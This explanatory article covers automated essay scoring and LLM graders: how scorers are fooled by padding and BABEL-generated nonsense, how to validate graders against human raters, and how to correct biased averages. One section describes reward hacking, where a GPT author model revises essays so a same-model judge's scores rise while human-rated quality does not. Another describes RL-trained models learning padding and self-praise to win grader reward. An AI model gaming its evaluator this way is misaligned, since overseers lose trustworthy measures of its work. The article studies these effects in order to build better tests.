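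The 0.6 is only an example, but there is good evidence that LLM graders' errors are correlated. When Wang and colleagues tested models on literature reviews, the models agreed with each other much more than with the human experts, as in the study of grant proposals.

Averaging does not reduce an error that every grader shares. If human raters would give a chatbot's essay 4.0 and three graders give it 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9, the average is 4.8. That looks precise because the scores are close together, but it is 0.8 points too high.

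Averaging can reduce a preference that only one grader has. If one of four graders favours its own family by 6.7 percentage points and the others are neutral, the average favours that family by only about 1.7 points. The panel's makeup therefore matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a balanced panel's mix of families altered 18.5% of the results. When the two human judges agreed with each other, even the balanced panel matched their verdict only 57% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42% of the time.

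Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a grader less weight on texts that are especially predictable to it. This could help when only one of the graders is familiar with a style. It would help much less if chatbot prose is more predictable than human prose to all of them, because no unfamiliar grader would be available to receive more weight.

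## What happens when text is revised to raise its score

An essay scorer can agree well with human raters on ordinary essays but fail on essays that someone has written or revised with the scorer in mind. ETS researchers tested this more than 20 years before people could ask a chatbot to revise an essay for a higher score.

### Writing to trick e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing specialists, linguists and students to write GRE essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The writers received a description of e-rater, including cue words it detected. Two trained readers scored the essays without knowing what each writer had intended.

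ETS's *Overview of Automated Scoring for the GRE® General Test* gives the results for 63 essays by 27 people. The writers expected 30 of the essays to score too high, and 26 did, eight of them by two points or more. They expected 24 to score too low, but only ten did. E-rater was within one point of a human rater on about 65% of the 63 essays, compared with more than 90% of the ordinary student essays in the same team's earlier study. The two human raters were within one point of each other on 92% of the 63 essays.

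Fairly simple tricks earned high scores from e-rater. According to the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013), some essays repeated whole paragraphs and got a 6 from e-rater but very low scores from human readers. Others used key phrases from the question but agreed with its argument instead of analysing it. ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays straight to human raters, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) note in a summary also called *Stumping e-rater*.

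### The BABEL generator

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, wanted to know whether an essay needed any meaning to score well. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of elaborate nonsense. One essay includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Perelman (2020) recalls in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the team met once a week for four weeks, and that the essays got high scores from all four scoring engines the team could try. One of these, My Access, gave an essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6 and strong marks for "focus and meaning", according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2014).

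Perelman also submitted BABEL's nonsense essays to a practice website that used e-rater to score answers to GRE questions. The table in *BABEL Generator* lists 38 scores: 16 sixes, 18 fives and four fours, an average of 5.32. GPT-4o's essays made sense, but they later got the same average from e-rater in the study by Zhong and colleagues. The exact match is a coincidence, because the BABEL essays were mostly much longer and Perelman used an older version of the engine.

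Length seems to have affected the scores a lot. BABEL normally produced about 500 words, so Perelman made longer essays by mixing the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords. The four essays that got a 4 were the four shortest, at 481 to 536 words, while every essay that got a 6 had at least 896. Only one essay went unscored, because its 1,071 words exceeded the website's limit.

The essays also had most of the other features that e-rater rewards. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list transition words, varied sentence structures, sophisticated vocabulary and an absence of errors. Perelman points out that BABEL did make errors, especially with articles and prepositions, but e-rater missed them. The essays' vocabulary was so unusual that its values didn't overlap at all with those of student essays. A human reader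 would take that as a sign that something was wrong, but e-rater added up the weighted values however unlikely they were in a real essay.

### What ETS's detector repairs

Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from three tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. Cahill and colleagues then used e-rater's own features to train a classifier that separates BABEL essays from student essays with similar scores. The classifier made no mistakes on 41,260 essays it hadn't seen.

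It also raised very few false alarms, flagging only 90 of 434,656 real test essays. (The paper's abstract gives 76, which is the total for only one of the five writing tasks.) Human raters had scored all but one of the 90 at 1 or lower, or had judged them impossible to score. ETS could therefore use the detector in an exam with little risk to honest students, and send any flagged essay to a second human rater.

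The detector doesn't change how e-rater scores the essays it lets through. A 2016 version of e-rater with new features, including a measure of coherence, lowered the scores of many BABEL essays to 3. But it made no difference on a task that asks students to compare two sources, where Perelman notes that almost all the BABEL essays still got a 5. The detector also depends on BABEL's strange vocabulary, so it would probably miss a chatbot essay that makes an empty argument in ordinary words. In *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) raise a similar concern about newer detectors, which may be used on essays from models they weren't trained on.

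Perelman calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could run BABEL during an exam. He worries more about students who learn to pad their essays and memorise rare words. The evidence is mixed. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. He also cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China markedly higher than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested that some students might have memorised long passages at coaching schools, which would make their essays grammatical and well organised but slightly off topic.

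Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that they addressed only one way of gaming the engine, and that partly nonsensical essays might be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from student essays well on four tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the fifth. The measure would help less with chatbot essays, because their words are usually related in meaning.

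### One model as writer and judge

Perelman's team had to study e-rater to learn what it rewarded. A language model that receives a score and written feedback on every draft can adapt to a grader without studying it first. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the same model both writes and grades the drafts.

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay in response. This cycle ran for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in both roles in some runs and GPT-4 in others. The judge scored conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and also gave an overall score.

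Human readers with a background in the humanities scored the essays with the same rubric. Three readers scored each version, and no reader saw two versions from the same run, so readers couldn't reward an essay simply for having changed.

In one sample run, the judge gave these scores to an essay about leading a school choral speaking team:

| | Original | After edit 1 | After edit 2 | After edit 3 |
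|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Details | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The judge's feedback after the first edit was to deepen the reflection. The author model added two sentences of general remarks about leadership, including "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration", and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. On the third edit, the author model returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the depth score by one point and the details score by two, so some of the movement in the scores is noise.

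Across all the essays, GPT-3.5's scores for the originals were close to the human scores. After editing, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the conventions part of the rubric. On the other parts, the human scores either levelled off after one edit or fell towards the end. Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking, raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

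The size of the gap depended on the model and on how much of the conversation each copy could see:

| Condition | Gap between judge and human readers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 | Smaller, with human scores rising in the later rounds |
| GPT-3.5 judge and author both see one previous round | Clear |
| GPT-3.5 judge and author both see three previous rounds | Larger |
| One GPT-3.5 copy sees one previous round and the other sees three | Not statistically significant |
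| A separate GPT-3.5 judge sees only the current essay | Small |

Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model misread the rubric in the same way, so the judge rewards the author's mistakes. The last row doesn't fit this explanation well, because the separate judge was also GPT-3.5 and should have rewarded them too. The shared conversation also seems to matter, perhaps because a judge that has just asked for more reflection scores the revision too high when the author adds some.

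With only 23 original essays, a gap could exist without being statistically significant. Pan and colleagues didn't try different models as author and judge, and both of their models are now old. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is today.

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports large gains from a similar loop with a newer model. GPT-4.1 wrote 50 successive versions of a text and scored its own work. The last version beat the highest-scoring of 50 separate drafts in 94% of comparisons. But another LLM grader made those comparisons, using a benchmark whose results have correlated with human judgments at up to 0.98. That correlation supports using the benchmark on ordinary text, but it might be lower for text that a model has repeatedly revised to raise its score from a similar grader.

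### Training models on automated scores

Revising an essay doesn't change the model that wrote it, but developers can also use a grader to train the model through reinforcement learning. The model writes many texts, the grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write like the high-scoring ones. If the grader gives higher scores to texts with a bad habit, the model may repeat that habit in everything it writes.

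*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes two such habits, writing too much and adding unnecessary explanations or praise of the text. It compares a model trained with a grader that returns only a number to one trained with a grader that writes an assessment. The first model's responses were 45% longer, and such explanations made up about 22% of its output, compared with less than 5% for the second.

In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues show how a grader can encourage overlong answers. In response to a request for 66 words, one answer had 688 words and another had 58. A general-purpose grader scored the long answer 0.37 and the short one 0.22, while human raters gave them 1 and 4 on a five-point scale. A small grader that the researchers had trained on human ratings scored the long answer 0.45 and the short one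 0.82.

Human readers have confirmed some of the gains from this kind of training. In *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), an LLM grader compared each new text with a reference text and awarded 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Whenever the model's text won, a better reference replaced the old one. The grader agreed with human judges at a rate of 0.75. One small Qwen model's average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5.

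Other LLM graders scored those benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned one grader's preferences. But LLM graders often share preferences, so the test with human annotators is more convincing. On 100 writing tasks, the annotators chose the trained models' texts more often than texts from the best models trained only on examples. This is good evidence that training on an imperfect grader can improve writing, although the annotators compared short-listed models and didn't measure how much of the rise in scores reflected better writing.

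*RLMR* (2025) illustrates the risk of relying on a single score. People who evaluated texts for 200 tasks were less satisfied with a model trained only on a writing score than with models whose reward also depended on following the instructions. The first model also did worse on content quality, which is closer to what a writing score should improve. Liang and colleagues report that human annotators preferred models trained with their small grader to models trained on measures such as word overlap with a reference answer, but those measures are easy to beat.

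Newer projects try to make the grader harder to exploit. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a grader that explains why one story is better than another. *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories using a detailed rubric, which penalises clichés that its developers noticed when comparing generated stories with human ones. It also caps the total reward, so the model gains nothing by raising the score past a certain point.

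### Why the winning draft is overrated

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the quality an examiner cares about from the measurable proxy for it. Perelman compares the proxy to the books in a house, which suggest that the owner is well read, although an owner can buy books just to give that impression.

A proxy can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a score equals a draft's true quality plus an error, and someone asks a chatbot for five drafts and keeps the one with the highest score:

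| Draft | Quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | −3 | 71 |
| B | 72 | +1 | 73 |
| C | 70 | +6 | 76 |
| D | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| E | 66 | −4 | 62 |

The errors add up to zero, so the grader is right on average. But draft C gets the highest score, 76, with exactly average quality, and two other drafts are better. Choosing the highest score favours both good drafts and drafts that the grader overrates.

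The effect grows with the number of drafts. Assume that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of q and e. On average, the part of the winner's lead that reflects real quality is then:

q² ÷ (q² + e²)

If q is 3 and e is 4, this is 9/25, or 36%. With an average quality of 70, the results are:

| Number of drafts | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Overrated by |
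|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 75.8 | 72.1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 72.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 74.5 | 8.0 |

Quality still improves here, but only about a third as much as the score does. Something similar may happen when training on a decent grader produces gains that human readers can see.

Quality can also fall if whatever raises the error makes the text worse. A grader that overvalues length overrates padded drafts the most, and padding usually harms a draft. In this example, choosing the highest-scoring draft stops improving quality on average once the correlation between quality and error reaches −0.75, and lowers quality if the correlation is more negative than that.

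If the winning draft got its high score by luck, a second score will probably be lower. Rescoring won't reveal a grader's bias toward padding, though, because a padded draft will get another high score.

### Products that suggest the edits and award the score

Grammarly, QuillBot and Writer all suggest edits and also score the text. In a score that counts suggestions, accepting one usually removes a deduction, whether or not the suggestion was right. Suppose Writer makes ten clarity suggestions on a 750-word essay, eight good and two that would damage the meaning, and that the edits don't trigger any new ones:

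| What the author does | Suggestions left | Clarity score | Sentences damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Accepts the eight good suggestions | 2 | 83 | 0 |
| Accepts all ten | 0 | 100 | 2 |

The author who accepts every suggestion gets the highest score but is the only one who ends up with damaged sentences. A careful author could also reach 100 by dismissing the two bad suggestions, but a program that applies every suggestion automatically would accept them.

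When the same product suggests changes and scores the result, a higher score is weak evidence that the revision helped, as in Ren and Wang's loop with GPT-4o. Grammarly's AI Grader both suggests changes and predicts the grade, so it has a problem like the one in Pan and colleagues' experiment, although it may not use the same model for both.

The better test is whether readers prefer the revised text. Ernst (2025), in *The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology on Improving Student Writing*, revised 85 opinion essays by American university students, making about 29 edits per essay based on suggestions from EasyBib Plus, a writing tool from the study-help company Chegg. Four writing instructors then chose the better version of each essay without knowing that software had been used. Each instructor judged 20 pairs alone, and all four judged the remaining five.

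In the 80 pairs that only one instructor judged, instructors chose the revised version 24 times, or 30% (95% confidence interval: 20% to 40%), which is significantly below the 50% expected by chance. Two instructors each chose it in nine of their 20 pairs, which is close to chance, while the other two chose it in two and four of theirs. All four said that the differences between versions were fairly small.

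Ernst tested only one product, in 2019, and decided himself which suggestions to accept, so students using a current tool might get better results. He doesn't report an automated score for either version. But a score based on the number of unresolved suggestions would probably have risen for nearly every essay, including most of those the instructors thought had got worse.

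## How to test a grader before using it on generated text

Anyone who plans to score chatbot text automatically can first test the grader by having qualified people score a small sample of the same texts. Suppose a university wants to know whether two chatbots, A and B, argue better than its first-year students. It has thousands of essays from each source, far more than its staff can read, and an LLM grader that scores essays from 1 to 6.

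### State the claim

The university should start by writing down the claim the scores must support. The claim "Chatbot A argues better than our first-year students", for example, depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. The claim also determines which essay questions, word limits, prompts and chatbot versions belong in the trial.

It helps to decide in advance what result would rule out the grader. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025) did this for an English exam with 2,394 candidates in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*. They predicted that human and machine totals would correlate above 0.80 and that fewer than 10% of scripts would have discrepancies. The correlation was 0.87, and about 1.5% of scripts had a discrepancy beyond the exam board's limits.

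Despite that correlation, the machine used less of the scale, never giving a total above 28, while human markers gave totals up to the maximum of 32. Coniam and colleagues treat the study as the first of three phases. The other two compare the machine with several independent markers and check its fairness to different groups. All the candidates were people, so a claim about how the machine scores chatbot text would need a separate trial.

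### Sample every source at random

The university should draw essays at random from each source, and students and chatbots should answer the same questions. If staff pick essays that look interesting, the grader's errors on them may not be typical. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, treats random sampling as essential because any later correction depends on it.

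Arawjo also warns against adjusting the grader on the essays used to test it. If someone reads the disagreements, rewords the prompt and then tests the new prompt on the same essays, the grader will look more accurate than it is. The university needs a separate set of essays for adjusting the prompt.

Arawjo recommends human scores for at least 30 texts from each source and sets a minimum of 15. Thirty is too few for many claims. If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, its average error can be estimated to within about 0.25 points from 30 essays. It takes about 84 essays to get within 0.15 points and about 200 to get within 0.10.

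### Collect blind ratings

At least two qualified people should score each sampled essay without seeing its source, the machine's score or each other's scores. Staff should mix essays from different sources and remove giveaways, such as a closing offer to make the essay longer. Raters may still guess which essays came from a chatbot. If they write down their guesses after scoring, the university can check whether they gave lower scores to essays they thought a chatbot wrote.

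Someone should also check the references separately, because a rater who reads for argument could easily miss an invented source. The human scores would then fail to reflect invented sources, just as the machine's do.

### Compare agreement and averages

The most widely used thresholds come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise them:

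| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human–machine agreement | QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 |
| Loss of agreement (human–human QWK minus human–machine QWK) | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference | Less than 0.15 |

The reasoning behind 0.70 is that its square is about 0.5, so the machine's scores account for roughly half of the variation in the human scores. The standardised mean difference is the machine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores.

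The university should calculate all three separately for each source. Its results might look like this:

| | Students | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human QWK | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Human–machine QWK | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Loss of agreement | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Human average | 3.70 | 4.60 | 4.40 |
| Machine average | 3.75 | 5.15 | 4.60 |
| Standard deviation of human scores | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
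| Standardised mean difference | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The grader passes every check on the student essays but fails all three on chatbot A's essays. On chatbot B's essays, it passes only the check on loss of agreement. The human raters' agreement with each other is also below 0.70 on both chatbots' essays, which can happen when the essays vary less in quality. The comparison with human–human agreement matters because a low human–machine QWK may be partly due to disagreement between the raters.

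Mixing the sources can hide the problem. If the sample had 900 student essays and 100 essays by chatbot A, the grader's scores would be only 0.10 points too high on average. The standardised difference would also be about 0.10, and the grader would pass.

Even on human writing, a grader can meet the thresholds and still predict the raters' underlying judgment poorly. Casabianca and colleagues describe a test question with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference between the machine's and the raters' average scores. Yet predicting the raters' underlying judgment from the machine's scores reduced the error by only 25% compared with giving every answer the average score.

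### Why a pass on student essays doesn't carry over

When a grader passes a test on student essays, this shows only that the features it rewards correlated with quality in those essays. The e-rater results suggest that the same features may not correlate with quality in chatbot essays.

Agreement between machine and human graders varies a lot even when people wrote all the texts. Rangel and Davalos (2026) note in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* that QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A university therefore can't rely on another university's trial, even for grading its own students' writing.

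ETS had a similar problem with e-rater after it began scoring the GRE. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) investigated notable differences between e-rater's average scores and human raters' for certain demographic groups. If good overall agreement can hide such differences for some groups of people, it can also hide them for text written by chatbots.

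### Score the same texts again

The university should then rescore perhaps 50 of the essays on another day with identical settings, and once more with the rubric reworded. Small random changes in the scores mostly cancel out in an average, but if every score rises, the university could mistake the rise for better writing.

Anyone who reports the scores should give the grader's exact version, prompt and settings, because nobody else can repeat the test without them. Arawjo's reporting checklist also includes all three.

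### Plant known faults

Agreement with raters doesn't show which faults a grader can detect. A more direct test is to take good essays, change one thing in each and score both versions:

| Change | What should happen to a score for argument |
|---|---|
| Replace a real reference with an invented one of the same length | Falls |
| Reverse the finding of a cited study | Falls |
| Delete the only evidence for the main claim | Falls |
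| Repeat a paragraph in different words | Doesn't rise |
| Change the names of people in an example | Stays the same |

The university can compare the size of each score change with how much scores vary when the same essay is rescored. It could also add ten spelling mistakes to another copy of each essay. If the mistakes lower the average by 0.8 points and the invented references lower it by 0.02, the score mostly reflects how clean the text is.

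Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, ran a similar test with real faults. They took AI-written passages that professional writers had edited, undid all the edits and reapplied them one at a time. Each edit raised the median score from their grader by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence that the grader responds to the kinds of fault those writers corrected.

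An LLM grader without a search engine may be unable to tell an invented reference from a real but obscure one. If it fails that part of the test, a better prompt probably won't help, and the university should check references separately. A grader that passes may still miss the errors a model makes on its own, which may be subtler than the planted ones.

### Repeat the test after an update

The university should keep its human-scored essays and rerun the trial whenever the grader's model, prompt or settings change. A newer grader isn't necessarily better. Rangel and Davalos gave the same 1,000 student essays to several generations of LLM graders. QWK with the human scores fell from 0.60 to 0.50 between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and from 0.50 to 0.39 between MiniMax-M2.7 and MiniMax-M3. But it rose from 0.43 to 0.49 between Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2.6.

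If chatbot A changes, people need to score a sample of the new version's essays too, because its strengths and writing patterns may be different.

### Correct the average

A grader that scores a chatbot too high can still be useful if the university measures the error and subtracts it:

corrected average = average of all the machine scores − average error on the texts that people also scored

Suppose the grader gives 5,000 essays by chatbot A an average of 5.10. People also scored 200 of these essays, chosen at random, and the machine was 0.55 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The corrected average is 5.10 − 0.55 = 4.55. The 95% margin of error comes almost entirely from the 200 essays:

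1.96 × 0.7 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.10

The university can therefore report 4.55, give or take 0.10. Without the correction, it would have reported 5.10, give or take about 0.02, which looks far more precise but is about half a point too high.

This correction is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, and it works even if nobody knows why the grader is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same design, with a large set of texts scored only by the machine and a small set also scored by people. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts this approach with the usual response to a biased grader, which is to try to build a better one.

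The machine scores do add something here. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 200 human scores alone would give a margin of about 0.12. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human scores the combined data are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human-scored texts, N is the total number of texts, and r is the correlation between human and machine scores. With 200 human-scored texts out of 5,000 and a correlation of 0.64, the combined data are as informative as about 330 human scores. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the grader if r² is below 0.2. For chatbot essays of very similar quality, r² could easily fall below 0.2 because there is little variation for the grader to predict.

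The correction fixes the average but not the individual scores. An essay with a machine score of 5.10 might deserve anything from about 3.2 to 5.9, so the corrected scores are no better than the uncorrected ones for picking the best draft. The correction also treats the human scores as the standard, so it passes on any bias the raters share.

Arawjo argues that researchers should always make this correction, however well the grader agrees with people. In simulations with no real difference between the groups, significance tests on uncorrected scores often found one. With yes-or-no judgments and a kappa of 0.81, which counts as almost perfect agreement, this happened about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was high, likely because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias produces a statistically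 significant difference.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses simulated scores for an app that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The developer adds rules for plainer writing, which improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter. The LLM grader gives longer text higher scores, so it scores the plainer version 0.08 points lower than the original. After the developer scores 15 pieces of feedback from each version by hand, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The usual check, which measures the grader's agreement with human scores, had not revealed the problem because agreement was high, at 0.83.

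### Why each model needs its own correction

Human scores are expensive, but measuring the grader's error on only one chatbot isn't enough to correct comparisons between chatbots. Subtracting the same number from every average leaves the gaps between them unchanged. In the university's trial, the grader scored chatbot A 0.55 points above chatbot B, while the raters scored it only 0.20 above, and a shared correction would leave the gap at 0.55. E-rater also inflated scores unequally, so a shared correction would have kept GPT-4o ahead of Gemini 1.5, although the human raters scored Gemini slightly higher.

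With yes-or-no judgments, a shared correction can make a comparison worse than no correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the share of answers that a grader accepts by using its error rates. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The corrected share of right answers is then:

(share accepted − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60)

If the grader accepts 75% of a model's answers, the formula gives 50%. Suppose another model is also right half the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and the grader accepts 66% of them. The grader accepts 78% of its answers overall, and the formula gives 60%. The acceptance rate is only three percentage points higher, but the result is off by ten because the formula divides by 0.30.

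Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two LLM graders judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions in mathematics and biology. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, when Mistral Large was the grader:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
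| One correction for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate prediction-powered correction for each | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Gemma did better in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The separate corrections correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Mistral Large's judgments barely separated Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones, and no correction can recover information that is missing from the grader's judgments.

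Exam answers are easier to mark as right or wrong than essays, so the size of these errors may not carry over to essays. But researchers should still follow Fiedler's advice to measure the grader's accuracy separately for each model, and to make a weaker claim if accuracy is poor or differs much between models.

### Calibrating LLM scores for essays

Subtracting a constant corrects a grader that scores everything too high, but not one that bunches its scores in the middle of the scale. Rangel and Davalos (November 2026) found this bunching in all 18 open-weight models they tested on essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that human raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that human raters had scored 1. Average errors ranged from −0.49 to +0.28, and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 differed by 0.32 points.

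None of the open-weight models reached a QWK of 0.70. The best, GLM-5.2, reached 0.604, compared with 0.745 between human raters. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.85.

Rangel and Davalos then used a small set of human-scored essays to convert the models' scores to the human scale. They averaged the scores from the three best models and combined that average with the logarithm of the essay's length. With one set of 100 essays, the formula was:

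s = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model score + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

They also used those essays to choose five cut-points that divide s into the scores 1 to 6. For example, all three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. Its value of s was about 3.7, which falls between the cut-points for a 4, so its calibrated score was 4. The human score was 5.

| Method | Human-scored essays used | QWK on other essays |
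|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 100 | 0.688 |
| Three models, without length | 100 | 0.621 |
| Three models and length | 25 | 0.716 |
| Three models and length | 100 | 0.758 |
| Three models and length | 400 | 0.771 |

A few dozen human scores therefore helped more than a larger model. The method also worked fairly well on new essay questions. When Rangel and Davalos fitted it to six questions and tested it on the seventh, QWK averaged 0.74 and was at least 0.70 on five of the seven. It did worst on a question about car-free cities, which had the longest essays. The adjustment for length made those scores less accurate than the best uncalibrated model's.

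The same adjustment would be a serious problem for chatbot text. In the formula above, doubling an essay's length adds almost a full point, and a chatbot can do that on request. The formula works for these students because those who wrote more also tended to get higher scores from the raters. Rangel and Davalos did not test generated essays. They advise against using length in consequential decisions and recommend reporting how well length alone predicts the scores, so that readers can see what the model adds.

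To score chatbot essays, the university could remove essay length from the scorer and fit the cut-points to human scores of each chatbot's essays. But if nearly all of those essays deserve a 4 or a 5, the sample will have too few weaker or stronger essays to set the cut-points for a 2 or a 6.

### A grader built on edited chatbot text

Developers can also build a grader for generated text from the start. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,282 AI-written passages of fiction and non-fiction, each 150 to 400 words long. Professional writers had edited every passage to remove problems such as clichés and unnecessary explanation, and each version had a quality score from 1 to 10. Two versions of the same passage have nearly the same content, so a grader that learns to prefer the edited one has to rely on differences in the writing.

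They trained several graders on 1,000 of these pairs. The best was a fairly small model, a modern relative of BERT, which learned both to pick the better of two passages and to score a single one. To test it, they combined five collections of comparisons into a benchmark of 4,729 pairs. Experts had chosen the better text in four of the collections, and members of the public in the fifth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One collection, Synthetic Mirror, pairs human text with AI text. The last column averages the results for the other four:

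| Grader | All five collections | Synthetic Mirror | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert edits | 74.3% | 99.8% | 67.9% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 65.0% | 100% | 56.2% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 25.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.5% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o did much worse than chance on Synthetic Mirror because it nearly always preferred the AI text. The detector got every pair right, although its makers designed it to recognise AI text rather than judge quality. A grader can therefore get a perfect score on that collection without any sense of good writing. On the other four collections, the trained grader's lead over o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, shrinks from ten percentage points to about four. The trained grader was right only 51% of the time on the public's choices between two chatbot answers. The general models in the table are now old, so the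 results don't show how a current one would do.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then checked the grader with nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts, and a model trained on the expert edits produced 20 revisions of each. The writers ranked three versions of each draft without the grader's help:

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| The grader's favourite revision | 1.58 |
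| A revision chosen at random | 2.09 |
| The original draft | 2.26 |

The same model wrote both revisions, so the difference between them is good evidence that the grader can recognise better writing. It also shows that picking the highest-scoring of 20 versions can help when the grader is good enough. The writers agreed with the grader's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the two scores were more than a point apart. Small differences in score mean little, because an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the scores were half a point apart or less.

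Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was not fully able to reward better human writing, because it had been trained only on AI text and edited AI text. On pairs of good human passages, it was right 67.3% of the time, about the same as o3. They therefore added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students to the training data. They gave each paragraph in the first group a score of 10 and each in the second a score of 7.5, without rating the paragraphs individually.

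The retrained grader gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. The medians for language models ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 when their prompts gave little detail about the content, and the newest models reached about 7 with detailed prompts. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the models were far behind trained writers. They may well be right, but every wholly human paragraph in the training data had a score of 7.5 or 10, so the grader could have learned to give high scores to anything that looked human. Testing the grader on badly written human paragraphs would show whether it had.
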